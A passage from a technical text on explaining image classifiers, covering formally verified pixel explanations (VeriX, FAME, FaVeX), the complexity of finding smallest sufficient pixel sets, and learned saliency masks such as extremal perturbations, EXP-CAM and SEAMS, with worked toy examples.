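The deletion algorithm makes one call to the verifier per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST image, and the order of the pixels affects the size of the explanation. VeriX, the system of Wu, Wu and Barrett, measures each pixel's sensitivity by changing it and recording how far the confidence in the predicted class falls, then tests the least sensitive pixels first. This order is meant to free many pixels that have little effect on the prediction before the influential ones use up the margin.

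VeriX can either set a pixel to 0 or reverse it, turning black into white and white into black, and this choice can change the explanation. In the four-pixel image, d is already black, so setting it to 0 has no effect. This puts d first in the order, and the algorithm returns {a, b, c}. Reversing d has a larger effect than reversing any other pixel, and the order becomes b, c, a, d. The algorithm then frees b and c and returns {a, d}, one of the smallest explanations. Wu, Wu and Barrett use reversal on MNIST because most of the background there is black.

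Both versions ignore the radius ε, although the explanation depends on it. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor, VeriX+, which lets each pixel vary by ε while the others stay fixed and calculates a lower bound on the predicted class's score. Pixels with the highest bounds come first. De Palma and colleagues instead bound the margin over the closest rival class, which seems better in principle. Using the predicted class's score alone would rank a pixel that lowers all scores equally as a greater threat to the prediction than one that raises only a rival's score, although only the second threatens it.

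A good order puts long runs of irrelevant pixels at the start, and VeriX+ uses this to make fewer verifier calls. It splits the sequence in half and tests whether it can free the whole first half. If it can, one call replaces hundreds. If not, it splits that half again and continues as in a binary search. With a complete verifier, this gives the same explanation as testing the pixels one by one in that order. The search needs only two calls when every pixel is irrelevant, but it needs more calls than one-by-one testing when every pixel belongs in the explanation, because all the batch tests fail.

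FaVeX, the system of De Palma and colleagues, addresses this weakness by starting with batches of pixels and giving the verifier a tenth of the usual time limit for each batch. As soon as the verifier fails on a batch, FaVeX switches permanently to single pixels, because long runs of irrelevant pixels are unlikely by that point in the order.

VeriX+ has an alternative search based on QuickXplain, an older algorithm for explaining why a set of constraints has no solution. It tests both halves of a set of pixels before dividing either. If the whole second half can be freed, the algorithm frees it before the first, which changes the order of the tests and often gives a somewhat smaller explanation. For m pixels it makes between ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 and 2(m − 1) calls, or 10 to 1,566 for an MNIST image.

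Wu, Li and colleagues also shorten the individual verifier calls. With ten classes, proving that the prediction holds means ruling out the other nine, each in a separate query. They start with the class that scores second highest on the original image. If a counterexample exists, one of the first queries usually finds it, and the verifier can skip the rest. Proving that the prediction holds still requires all nine queries.

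### Freeing a batch with one certificate

Boumazouza and colleagues consider all of these orders circular. Choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, but the explanation is computed to find that out. Their method, FAME, uses more than the verifier's yes-or-no answer. The linear bounds contain a separate term for each pixel, so FAME can calculate how much changing each pixel could weaken the prediction and add up these amounts.

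Write t for the predicted class. For every rival class i, CROWN supplies weights W_i and a constant w_i such that

f_i(x′) − f_t(x′) ≤ W_i · x′ + w_i for every x′ in the region Ω

Let u_i be the value of the right-hand side at the original image. It is negative when the bound confirms that t beats i there. If pixel j can range from l_j to h_j, the most it can add to the right-hand side is

g_ij = max( W_ij (h_j − x_j), W_ij (l_j − x_j) )

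The batch certificate for a set F of pixels is then

Φ(F) = max over i ≠ t of ( u_i + sum of g_ij over all j in F )

If Φ(F) ≤ 0, no choice of values for the pixels in F can raise any rival class above t, so all of F can be freed together. The inequality must be strict if a tie counts as a change of class. The sum accounts for joint effects, which separate tests miss.

The four-pixel classifier has one rival, not-A, with u = −5.5 and contributions of 3, 2, 2 and 4 from pixels a, b, c and d. For b and c together, the certificate is −5.5 + 2 + 2 = −1.5, so both can be freed in one step. For a and d it is −5.5 + 3 + 4 = 1.5, so the step is refused. The largest batch contains as many pixels as possible without their total contribution exceeding 5.5. With one rival, it can be found by adding pixels in order from the smallest contribution, which frees b and c and leaves {a, d}.

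With ten classes there are nine such limits, one for each competing class, and a pixel that uses up none of one limit may use up much of another. This version of the packing problem is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule. For each pixel, it computes the largest fraction the pixel would use of what remains of any limit at the original image, and it repeatedly adds the pixel for which this fraction is smallest. On the networks tested, the explanations from one round were on average within nine pixels of those from an exact solver.

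When many pixels may vary at once, the linear bounds can become so loose that u_i is positive for some rival, and FAME can't free any pixels. To avoid this, FAME first considers only images in which at most m pixels differ from the original. This smaller region has tighter bounds, and it contains every fill of a batch of up to m pixels, so the certificate is valid for that batch. FAME tries different values of m and frees the largest batch it finds. It then recalculates the bounds for a region where the freed pixels and at most m others may vary, and repeats the search until no batch passes. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels by binary search with the same kind of bounds.

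The result is minimal only relative to those bounds, and a stronger verifier may free more pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore add an optional second phase. Attacks first identify pixels that must stay, which is the step that can safely run in parallel. VeriX+ then tests the rest with a complete verifier.

### A smaller network and recycled searches

Verifying a smaller network also reduces the computation per call. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge neurons that behave similarly over the region. Suppose two neurons have values in [0.97, 1] and [0.98, 1], and a neuron in the next layer weights them by 2 and −1. Their combined contribution lies between 2 × 0.97 − 1 = 0.94 and 2 − 0.98 = 1.02. The reduced network drops both neurons and uses this interval as their contribution. It therefore outputs a range for each score, which always contains the original network's score.

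A set of pixels is sufficient for the reduced network when the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class. The set is then also sufficient for the original network, because the score ranges contain the original network's scores. If a set fails this test, it may be insufficient for the original network too, or the intervals may be too wide to show that it is sufficient, and there is no way to tell which from the reduced network.

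The method deals with such failures by refinement. It computes an explanation on a heavily reduced network, restores some of the neurons, and tries to free more of the pixels still in the explanation. As the network grows, the explanation shrinks, until it is minimal for the original network too. A user can stop at any stage and still have a sufficient set. In the example Bassan, Elboher and colleagues show, a small fraction of the network was enough to free most of the pixels that could be freed.

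FaVeX leaves the network unchanged and reuses work between calls. Consecutive checks differ by only one or a few pixels, so branch and bound tends to split on the same neurons. FaVeX therefore starts each check with the final list of cases from the previous one and divides them further only where necessary. This can be counterproductive when the list is long or the previous check ran out of time, so FaVeX then usually starts afresh.

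FaVeX reuses attacks in a similar way. A failed attack still ends at an image close to a change of class. For the next check, FaVeX holds the earlier pixels at their values in that image and varies only the newly freed pixel, from 128 starting points in parallel. This search covers a small but promising part of the region. On the smallest networks tested, it accounted for most of the speed-up over VeriX+'s binary search.

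### When the verifier runs out of time

If the verifier stops without an answer for a pixel, the deletion algorithm keeps that pixel. The final set is still sufficient, because the algorithm frees a pixel only after a proof. But it may not be minimal, since some pixels may have been kept only because a proof took too long. Such a set is called a weak abductive explanation. When Wu, Wu and Barrett replaced their complete verifier with one that only calculates bounds, the average MNIST explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels.

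On large networks, pixels are normally kept because the verifier times out. De Palma and colleagues computed ordinary explanations for a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per check. After hours of computation per image, the verifier had found no counterexample for any kept pixel. Every one of those pixels was kept because its check timed out, so the explanations gave no evidence that any particular pixel was needed.

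They responded by changing the definition. FaVeX can sort the pixels into three groups:

- **Invariant pixels** are those the verifier has proved it can free together.
- **Counterfactual pixels** are those for which it found a counterexample.
- **Unknown pixels** are those on which it ran out of time.

The explanation consists of the counterfactual and unknown pixels. In later checks, FaVeX lets a timed-out pixel continue to vary, whereas the ordinary algorithm holds it at its original value. This enlarges the region each check must cover, which makes counterexamples easier to find and proofs harder. On the same large network, explanations of MNIST digits averaged 457 pixels over three images, and 207 of those pixels now had a counterexample.

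The four-pixel image illustrates the new labels. If the pixels are tested in the order a, b, c, d and the verifier runs out of time on b, the ordinary algorithm keeps b fixed. It then frees c, because a and c can lower the score only to 0.5, and ends with the explanation {b, d}. FaVeX instead leaves b free while it tests c. With a, b and c black, the score is −1.5, so FaVeX labels c a counterfactual pixel. It also labels d counterfactual, and its explanation is {b, c, d}, with b marked as unknown.

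This set is sufficient but larger than necessary. The label on c is also weaker than it would be in the ordinary algorithm, where a counterexample shows that the pixel cannot join those already proved free. Here it shows only that c can change the class in combination with a and b, and nobody has proved that b is harmless. The counterfactual pixels alone are not guaranteed to be sufficient, because the proof requires the unknown pixels to be kept as well. De Palma and colleagues argue that the split is still more informative, since it separates pixels with demonstrated influence from pixels about which nothing is known. Their argument is reasonable for a network where the alternative is a block of several hundred timeouts.

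However, the algorithm does not always meet their formal definition, which requires that the verifier be unable to prove any kept pixel free alongside the invariant ones. In the four-pixel run, c violates this requirement because the verifier could prove that a and c can go free together. So does the eighth feature in the paper's own nine-feature example, which is provably free in the ordinary run but counterfactual in the new one. The theorem that FaVeX always satisfies the definition therefore appears to be wrong, though the proof of sufficiency is unaffected. A second pass that holds the unknown pixels fixed could free pixels like c, but it would bring back the slow checks that the new definition was meant to avoid. With a complete verifier there are no unknown pixels, and the two definitions coincide.

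### The network in the proof and the network in use

A proof applies to the network as the verifier models it. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a network in the usual theoretical way, with rational weights and exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of nearly every operation. If the worst fill leaves a margin of one millionth, a property proved for the exact function may not hold for the program that classifies the images. The verifier may also round, so a bound it reports as slightly positive could be slightly negative. Requiring a margin well above the rounding error would deal with both problems, but the explanation would have to keep more pixels.

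Verifiers can also contain programming errors. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that bugs have undermined the guarantees of verifiers whose algorithms were sound. One remedy is for the verifier to write out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on the image and looking at the class. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists requires a record of the whole case analysis. Marabou, the verifier behind VeriX and VeriX+, can produce this record as a tree, but the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Producing it takes a lot of memory and requires switching off some of the verifier's optimisations.

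An abductive explanation needs less proof checking than the number of verifier calls suggests. Sufficiency is a single claim about the final set of free pixels, so one checkable proof is enough, however many calls it took to find that set. Minimality requires one counterexample for each kept pixel, and each counterexample can be confirmed by running the network once. An explanation with 150 pixels would therefore come with one proof and 150 counterexample images.

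Elboher and colleagues propose to shorten the proof by merging neurons. The first part of their proof shows that the reduced network has the desired property, and the second shows that the reduced network's ranges contain the original network's scores. Together they imply that the original network has the property too. The tree should be smaller because the reduced network has fewer neurons to split on. They have not yet implemented or evaluated the design, and it covers only single verification problems, so its benefit for explanations is still speculative.

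### Why the smallest set is out of reach

The deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal explanation with one verifier call per pixel. Finding an explanation with the fewest pixels is much harder, because an algorithm has to rule out all smaller sets, and their number grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that this difficulty is unavoidable for ReLU networks in general, including those with continuous inputs. Earlier results covered binary inputs. The difficulty depends on the kind of sufficiency:

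| Kind of sufficiency | Finding a smallest sufficient set | Guaranteeing a size within a given factor of the smallest, for n pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | NP-complete | NP-hard for a factor of n^(1−ε) |
| Robust | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-hard for a factor of n^(1/2−ε) |
| Probabilistic | NP^PP-hard | NP-hard for a factor of n^(1−ε) |

(In the last column, ε is any positive number, however small, and has nothing to do with the radius of a perturbation region.)

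The problem is to decide whether a sufficient set of at most k pixels exists, and the classes in the middle column reflect how hard it is to check a proposed set. Under a fixed fill, one run of the network is enough to check it, so the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. For robust sufficiency, the check is itself a search through all fills, which places the problem a level higher, in Σ₂ᴾ. For probabilistic sufficiency, the check involves calculating a probability over all fills, which places the problem in NP^PP. Computer scientists widely believe that both Σ₂ᴾ and NP^PP are strictly harder than NP.

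The baseline problem is hard even though each check is fast, because an algorithm that always found the smallest sufficient set could solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Given a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, we can build a network that treats a white pixel as "yes" and a black pixel as "no". It outputs A when the formula is true, and also when all pixels are white. When we explain the all-white image with black fill, keeping a pixel sets its variable to "yes" and hiding it sets the variable to "no". A sufficient set smaller than the whole image therefore exists exactly when some assignment other than all "yes" makes the formula true.

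Even approximating the smallest set is hard. Returning all n pixels is within a factor of n of the smallest set, as long as that set isn't empty. Under baseline sufficiency, no fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP. For robust sufficiency, the factor is about the square root of n. That would be 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, but the theorem describes how the difficulty grows with n and doesn't give a bound for any particular image size.

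As Bassan, Eliav and Gur note, these worst-case results don't directly apply to the running time of heuristic methods, and the problem may well be easier for trained networks than for networks constructed to encode logical formulas. A good order can also lead the deletion algorithm to a smallest explanation, as it did with {a, d}. But on an image with hundreds of pixels, the algorithm cannot determine whether the explanation it found is a smallest one.

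The baseline result also applies to learned masks. Training a mask with black or blurred fill is an attempt to find a small sufficient set under that fill, which is the NP-complete problem in the first row of the table. Optimising a soft mask may give a result far larger than the smallest sufficient set. Unless P = NP, neither a longer run nor a better optimiser can make the method both fast and always close to the smallest. If the binary version of a mask keeps 5% of the pixels and preserves the class, those pixels are sufficient under that fill, but 1% might also have been enough.

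## How masks are learned

Gradient descent learns a mask by adjusting it to reduce a loss, a number that is lower for better masks. The conclusions we can draw about the prediction from the finished mask depend on how the loss is defined and how close gradient descent came to the lowest possible loss.

### Score, area and roughness

The preservation version of Fong and Vedaldi's method looks for a mask m that makes this quantity as large as possible:

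f_c(edited image) − λ · area(m) − β · roughness(m)

The first term is the network's confidence in class c after the fill replaces the hidden pixels. The area is the sum of the mask values, which for a binary mask is the number of kept pixels. The roughness measures how much each mask value differs from its neighbours. A 5 × 5 block of kept cells has 20 borders with hidden cells, while 25 isolated cells have 100, so this term favours compact regions. The user chooses the weights λ and β.

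Without the roughness term, the search tends to find finely patterned masks that exploit quirks of the network. To avoid such masks, Fong and Vedaldi also learn the mask on a coarse grid of 28 × 28 cells and enlarge it eightfold. They randomly shift it by up to three pixels during optimisation so that the result cannot depend on exact alignment.

The formula for roughness also affects how sharp the mask's edges are. Fong and Vedaldi raise each difference to the third power. A sudden edge from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to the roughness, but a fade in four steps of 0.25 adds only 4 × 0.25³ = 0.0625, so the formula favors blurry edges. Some later methods add up the absolute differences instead, so both edges add 1.

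The deletion version minimises the confidence plus a penalty on the number of hidden pixels, and can give a very different answer for the same image. In the four-pixel classifier with black fill, keeping pixel a alone preserves class A, but destroying class A requires hiding a, b and c, because any one of them is enough for the class. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, call the two results the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region, and show both for a photograph of seals. The sufficient region is a small patch with parts of one seal's face. A person would struggle to recognise it, yet the network is over 90% confident that it shows a seal. The destroying region is much larger because it has to remove all the evidence for seals.

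### Weights without a unit

The weight λ sets how much confidence or score the optimiser will give up to hide one more pixel. The four-pixel classifier shows how much depends on it. With black fill, the score under a soft mask is 3m_a + 2m_b + 2m_c − 1.5. If we maximise this score minus λ times the area, each pixel stays only if its weight in the score is larger than λ:

| λ | Kept pixels | Score | Class |
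|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | a, b, c | 5.5 | A |
| between 2 and 3 | a | 1.5 | A |
| above 3 | none | −1.5 | not-A |

All three masks are optimal for their objectives, but the first keeps two more pixels than necessary and the last does not preserve the class. Only the middle range gives a minimal sufficient set, and nothing in the objective indicates where that range lies. Multiplying the network's score by 10 leaves every image's class unchanged but moves the useful range to between 20 and 30. Doubling an image's resolution has a similar effect, because the same region then contains four times as many pixels.

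Using the confidence in place of the score limits the first term to values between 0 and 1, but λ must still be chosen, and the best mask can be a soft one. For example, if the confidence in A is 1/(1 + exp(−score)) and λ is 0.1, the optimum has m_a = 1 and m_b + m_c ≈ 0.69, divided between b and c in any way. Each further increase in m_b or m_c raises the confidence by less than an equal increase before it, and the optimum is reached when the gain in confidence no longer exceeds the added penalty.

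### Extremal perturbations

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, argued that response, area and roughness are not commensurate, so different weights produce different masks with no clear way to compare them. They fixed the area in advance and searched for the mask of that area with the highest score:

m_a = the mask of area a, within a family of smooth masks, that maximises f_c(edited image)

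To impose the area, Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with the sorted values of an ideal binary mask. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. If the mask should keep two of four pixels, the ideal list is (0, 0, 1, 1). The mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) sorts to (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9), so its penalty is 0.22. A mask with 0.5 everywhere has the right total area but a penalty of 1, so the penalty also pushes the values towards 0 and 1. The penalty still needs a weight, but this weight is easy to choose because it should be as large as is numerically feasible. Fong and colleagues start at 300 and double it twice during the run.

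Smoothness comes from the way they build the mask. Each cell of a coarse grid spreads its value over a small disc that fades at the edge, and each pixel takes the largest value that reaches it. Ordinary smoothing takes an average, which would turn a single 1 among zeros into a small fraction. Taking the largest value leaves it at 1, so the mask can be smooth and nearly binary at once. (The program uses a softened maximum, because with an exact one only a single cell would receive a gradient.)

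The last step is to optimize a separate mask for each of several areas: 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. Each run starts from a mask that keeps everything and takes 1,600 steps of gradient descent, with the removed areas blurred. The program reports the smallest area, a*, whose mask reaches a threshold, usually the network's score on the original image. This threshold is often stricter than preserving the class, but small masks can meet it. In a photograph of a porcupine, a mask that kept about 15% of it scored higher than the whole image.

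### Does no smaller mask do as well?

Fong and colleagues conclude that any mask smaller than the extremal one falls short of the threshold. If so, a single mask would also describe the network's response to every smaller mask. Their conclusion follows from their definitions only if each m_a is the best mask of its area, the sweep covers every area below a*, and "any mask" means any mask in the smooth family under blur fill. The algorithm doesn't meet the first two conditions.

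The simpler problem is that the sweep tests only certain mask areas. If the 10% mask fails and the 20% mask succeeds, the sweep returns 20%, although an 11% mask might have been enough.

Gradient descent can also miss the best mask of a given area. Take an image with three white pixels p, q and r, black fill, and a network with the score

max(3p, 2q + 2r) − 2.5

Pixel p is sufficient alone, with a score of 0.5, and so are q and r together, with a score of 1.5. Suppose we use the weighted objective with λ = 1.5 and start with every pixel kept. Since 2q + 2r = 4 is larger than 3p = 3, small changes to p don't affect the score, so the area penalty removes p. Pixels q and r stay because each adds 2 to the score and only 1.5 to the penalty. The search ends at {q, r}, where the objective is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5. The mask {p} is better, with an objective of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, but no small step leads there.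 A sweep over fixed areas could fail in the same way. If its one-pixel search ended at q or r, neither of which is sufficient alone, the sweep would give two pixels as the minimum. Photographs that contain the same evidence twice, such as those showing two dogs, may well have this structure.

The restriction to smooth masks matters too, because a scattered set of pixels outside the family might reach the threshold with a smaller area.

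Fong and colleagues checked whether larger masks ever scored lower than smaller ones, as would sometimes happen if the searches worked badly. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the scores of the masks below a* never fell as the area grew. This suggests that the searches are fairly consistent, but the evidence is weaker than the percentage implies. The check compares only areas below a*, so with the six standard areas there is nothing to compare when a* is 5% or 10%. A search that misses the best mask at every area could also still produce scores that rise steadily.

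The sweep shows that some mask of area a* reaches the threshold under blur, so a* is an upper limit on the smallest area that does. Because the underlying problem is NP-complete, a few thousand gradient steps couldn't be expected to prove more.

### EXP-CAM: a small network for each image

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) return to a weighted objective, with more terms, in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*. They train a small neural network to output the mask, rather than optimising the mask values directly. The network is trained from scratch for every image, while the classifier stays unchanged. Their fuller account, *EXP-CAM*, lists seven losses. In the table, x is the image, m the mask, y the predicted class and p the classifier's confidences. The image multiplied by the mask is e, in which hidden pixels are 0.

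| Loss | Formula | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | weighted sum over layers of the distance between the activations for x and for e | e produces the same intermediate values in the classifier |
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y(e) | high confidence in the original class |
| KL divergence | KL(p(x) ‖ p(e)) | the same confidences for all classes |
| Area | sum of m | fewer kept pixels |
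| Binarisation | sum of m − m² | mask values close to 0 or 1 |
| Total variation | sum of absolute differences between neighbouring mask values | compact regions |
| Robustness | −log p_y(m·x + (1 − m)·r), with r drawn from Gaussian noise | the class survives when noise fills the hidden pixels |

The first loss, activation matching, requires much more than sufficiency, because it penalises a mask that preserves the class but changes how the classifier arrives at it. With the matching losses alone, the mask keeps nearly the whole image, because the whole image matches itself perfectly. The area loss shrinks the mask but tends to leave scattered specks, which total variation joins into regions. When Suhail and colleagues drop the area loss for a photograph of a dog, the mask expands to cover the entire animal.

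The small network outputs values between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns them into a binary mask. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the output for some pixel is 0.45, so the pixel is hidden. A slightly higher output would leave it hidden, so the gradient is zero and training cannot adjust the output. EXP-CAM solves this with the straight-through estimator, a standard trick that applies the threshold when computing the loss but ignores it when computing the gradient. If, according to this gradient, a higher mask value would lower the loss, training raises the 0.45, and the pixel switches from hidden to kept once the value passes 0.5.

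This has a real advantage over soft masks, because the classifier sees binary masks throughout the training and the definitions of sufficiency apply to them directly. The price is an inexact gradient. It describes the effect of a tiny change, but the pixel jumps all the way from 0 to 1, and the loss may rise as a result. (The binarisation loss can only act on the values before the threshold, as it is zero for any binary mask.)

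Suhail and colleagues call the robustness loss an abductive constraint. The loss makes the mask less dependent on the zero fill, but because it uses random noise, it provides at best probabilistic sufficiency.

The cross-entropy and KL losses pull in different directions. Cross-entropy is lowest when the confidence in the original class is 100%, KL divergence when it equals the original confidence. With weights w_CE and w_KL and an original confidence of p, the two together are lowest at

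(w_CE + w_KL · p) / (w_CE + w_KL)

For a picture of zucchini, EXP-CAM uses weights of 16 and 5, which put the balance at 0.90, and masking raised the confidence from 0.59 to 0.89. For a window shade, weights of 25 and 7.5 put the balance at 0.82, and the confidence rose from 0.22 to 0.78. Suhail and colleagues attribute such increases to removing irrelevant background. That may be part of the reason, but the loss rewards higher confidence in any case, so the increase is poor evidence that the background had been lowering the network's confidence.

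Weights are also harder to set with seven terms than with three. The area weight is 5.3 for a picture of jackfruit, 45 for the zucchini, 80 for the window shade and 100 for handwritten digits, and the other weights change as well. EXP-CAM gives no rule for setting them beyond tuning them to the task. It describes this as an advantage, because users can ask for smaller or larger explanations. But the size of a mask then depends on the chosen weights as well as the classifier, so a small mask does not show that the network needed little evidence.

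### SEAMS: a budget and a three-part fill

SEAMS, a method by Trędowicz and colleagues, reduces the number of loss terms again, to two. It optimises a soft mask directly at full resolution. It starts from one unrestricted number per pixel, makes these numbers positive, rescales them so that their average equals a budget α, and caps them at 1. Suppose four pixels have the positive values 4, 2, 1 and 1, whose average is 2, and the budget is 0.5. Dividing by 2 and multiplying by 0.5 gives the mask (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25). If the first value rises, the average rises with it, and the other three mask values fall. The pixels therefore share a limited total, and in practice the masks end up nearly binary without a binarisation loss.

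The budget is itself learned. It starts at 0.25, and the loss charges for it:

average of (output for the edited image − output for the original)² + 2α

The output can be the confidence in a class or one of the network's internal representations of the image. For class confidence, the squared difference penalises an increase from the original value as much as an equal decrease, so SEAMS does not inherently favour raising the confidence.

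Each edited image mixes the original with a distractor and a heavily blurred copy. The distractor is a copy of the original that has been randomly rotated, swirled, recoloured and cut with holes. A pixel with mask value M takes a share M from the original, up to a share α from the distractor, and the rest from the blurred copy. The distractor is meant to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring, but its share shrinks with the budget. When the target was a class, the final budgets averaged 1.0 to 1.7% on the four networks tested, so by the end a hidden pixel was more than 98% blur. The distractor can matter early in the run, but the finished mask has mainly been tested against blur.

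A run takes 2,000 steps. At each step the program draws four new distractors and blurs, forms four edited images, and randomly crops, rotates and recolours them before passing them to the network. The mask has to preserve the output on average over all these changes.

The weight of 2 on the budget is the same for every image and network, which is an improvement on tuning it by hand, but its effect depends on the network's original confidence in the class. If that confidence is 90%, losing the class completely adds at most 0.81 to the loss, about as much as a budget of 40%. If it is 10%, losing the class adds at most 0.01, as much as a budget of 0.5%, so the mask with the lowest loss may be one that loses the class.

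Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with nine other methods by ranking pixels by mask value and hiding them in that order. One set of tests fills the hidden pixels with an average colour. The others use ROAD, which estimates each hidden pixel from its neighbours and adds noise. The table gives the results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches). All numbers are the confidence in the class, in per cent, and the first and the last two rows average it over many stages of hiding.

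| Test | SEAMS | Best other method | Extremal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked pixels hidden first, average colour | 68.1 | 61.9 | 55.7 |
| Top 10% kept, ROAD | 74.2 | 56.4 | 23.7 |
| Top 20% kept, ROAD | 80.2 | 75.3 | 47.7 |
| Lowest-ranked hidden first, ROAD | 80.2 | 83.1 | 70.4 |
| Highest-ranked hidden first, ROAD (lower is better) | 39.7 | 23.2 | 44.4 |

SEAMS does best when few pixels remain, the case it optimises for. It ranks second in the fourth test and fourth in the last. The last test resembles the deletion version, in which a method has to find all the evidence for a class. This puts a mask that stops at the first sufficient part at a disadvantage. Results on a second transformer were similar.

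The large lead at 10%, though, is better evidence about how the mask ranks pixels than about whether it is sufficient. These tests used a setting that takes less compute, with 500 steps and the median of three masks. On 100 of the images, runs of only 50 steps did better at 10% than runs of 500 (79.6 against 73.1). Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer run gives a sparser mask, which ranks fewer pixels. With a final budget of 1.5%, at most 3% of the pixels can have a mask value above one half, so most of the top 10% would be pixels that count as hidden under the mask.

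ROAD also favours scattered pixels, because it can reconstruct much of an image from pixels spread evenly across it. On a smaller transformer, keeping a random 10% of the pixels left a confidence of 51.6%, compared with 58.8% for SEAMS and 28.3% for integrated gradients, a common heatmap method. The compact shape of extremal perturbations therefore probably explains much of their very low result.

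### One network for all images

SEAMS and EXP-CAM start afresh for every image. The alternative is amortised explanation, which means training a network once, on many images, to predict masks for new ones. Dabkowski and Gal did this in the same year that Fong and Vedaldi published their method. Their loss covers preservation and deletion together:

10 · roughness(m) + 0.001 · average(m) − log p_c(kept part) + 5 · p_c(hidden part)^0.3

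The last term is the confidence that remains when the pixels the mask would keep are removed instead. The exponent stops this term from shrinking too early. At a confidence of 1%, 0.01^0.3 is still about 0.25.

Dabkowski and Gal trained the masking network on 250,000 ImageNet images. It takes an image and a class and returns a mask for that class. At first, its masks marked the main object whatever the class. To correct this, they gave it a wrong class 30% of the time and applied only the area penalty, so that an empty mask scored best. They filled the removed parts of the image with a blurred copy half of the time and a random colour with noise the other half, to prevent the network from adapting to a single fill. The trained network processes more than a hundred images per second.

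Speed was only one of their reasons. They also argue that a mask optimised for one image overfits to it, since the search can use any pattern that happens to work there. A masking network uses the same parameters for all images, which makes such patterns harder to produce. EXP-CAM gets only part of this benefit. Its masks also come from a network, which may favour regular shapes, but that network is trained on only one image.

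Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, in *What You See is What You Classify*, train a network that returns masks for all classes at once. They reuse the sorting idea from extremal perturbations, but set a lower and an upper limit on the area instead of a single value, because objects differ in size. For the hidden part of the image, they reward confidences spread evenly over the classes. Like Dabkowski and Gal, they train with the images' correct labels. On an image that the classifier gets wrong, such a network therefore learns what would support the correct answer rather than what explains the classifier's answer.

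A recent successor, *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026), predicts a ranking of the pixels and trains directly on two common tests of heatmaps. The insertion test starts from a blank image, adds the pixels from most to least important, and averages the classifier's confidence over all the stages. The deletion test removes the pixels in the same order, so a low average is better. Both tests depend on sorting, which has no useful gradient, so the method replaces the exact order with a soft one. A table holds a weight between 0 and 1 for each pixel at each position in the ranking, and every row and column sums to 1. A pixel's weights for the first k positions add up to its value in a soft mask of the top k pixels, which does have a gradient. To keep the tables manageable, the method ranks regions during training, on grids of varying size. At the end, the user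 can add a few gradient steps for the image at hand, which combines prediction with per-image optimization.

A ranking gives one mask for each k, and each mask lies inside the next. The best masks aren't always nested. In the three-pixel example, the best single pixel is p but the best pair is {q, r}, so no ranking can give both. A method that searches separately for each area can.

Amortised methods also do less checking. A per-image method runs the classifier hundreds of times on edited versions of the image it is explaining. The networks of Dabkowski and Gal and of Stalder and colleagues don't use the classifier at all after training. Their loss was low on average over the training images, but the classifier could still fail to recognise the class in a new image once the mask is applied. Running the classifier once on the masked image would reveal this, but the procedure doesn't include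 that step.

### What a low loss certifies

A low total loss doesn't show that a mask is sufficient, since the best mask for a large λ can be empty. The part of the loss that concerns the prediction is more informative. Let L be the average of −log p_y over random fills from some distribution, as in EXP-CAM's robustness loss. Whenever the class changes, p_y is at most one half, so that fill contributes at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the average. It follows that

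probability that the class changes ≤ L / 0.69

If L is 0.05, the class stays the same for at least 92% of the fills. This is a statement of probabilistic sufficiency, and it holds only if L is the true average loss for the final binary mask. The loss recorded during training is an estimate from a limited number of fills, and it may come from an earlier or softer version of the mask, so the user should measure it again on the final mask with fresh fills.

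Even then, the bound applies only to that distribution. Trędowicz and colleagues tested their finished masks by filling the hidden pixels with plain grey, which the optimisation had not used. Average confidence in the class over ten images was 0.68, against 0.93 with blur. For a picture of a spaniel, confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.34.

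## How a learned mask can mislead

Replacing blur with grey spoiled the mask for the spaniel, but a mask can also mislead when the fill stays the same. The class may change when the user turns a soft mask into a set of pixels, or the mask may add shapes to the image. The network may also assign high confidence to remnants that a person cannot recognise. The same optimiser can find a mask for a class that the network did not predict.

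### From soft values to kept pixels

Suppose a mask gives every pixel of the four-pixel image the value 0.25, and the fill is black. The three white pixels fade to a quarter of their brightness, the score is 0.25 × (3 + 2 + 2) − 1.5 = 0.25, and the class is still A. If the user then keeps only the pixels with values above a cutoff of 0.5, none remain, so the image turns black, the score drops to −1.5 and the class becomes not-A. A cutoff of 0.2 keeps all four pixels. Because the mask ranks all the pixels equally, no cutoff gives {a}, even though {a} is sufficient under black fill.

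A soft value measures how far a pixel has faded, not how much the prediction needs it. Here, pixel a, which is enough on its own, has the same value as pixel d, which has no effect under black fill. A large network may also recognise a faint copy of a whole photograph even though the cutoff would remove every pixel.

Two soft masks can have the same score and the same lowest possible loss but give different sets after the cutoff. In the earlier example with λ = 0.1, a had the value 1 while b and c shared a total of about 0.69. If b and c split it equally, both are below 0.5 and the cutoff keeps only a. If b has all of it, the cutoff keeps a and b.

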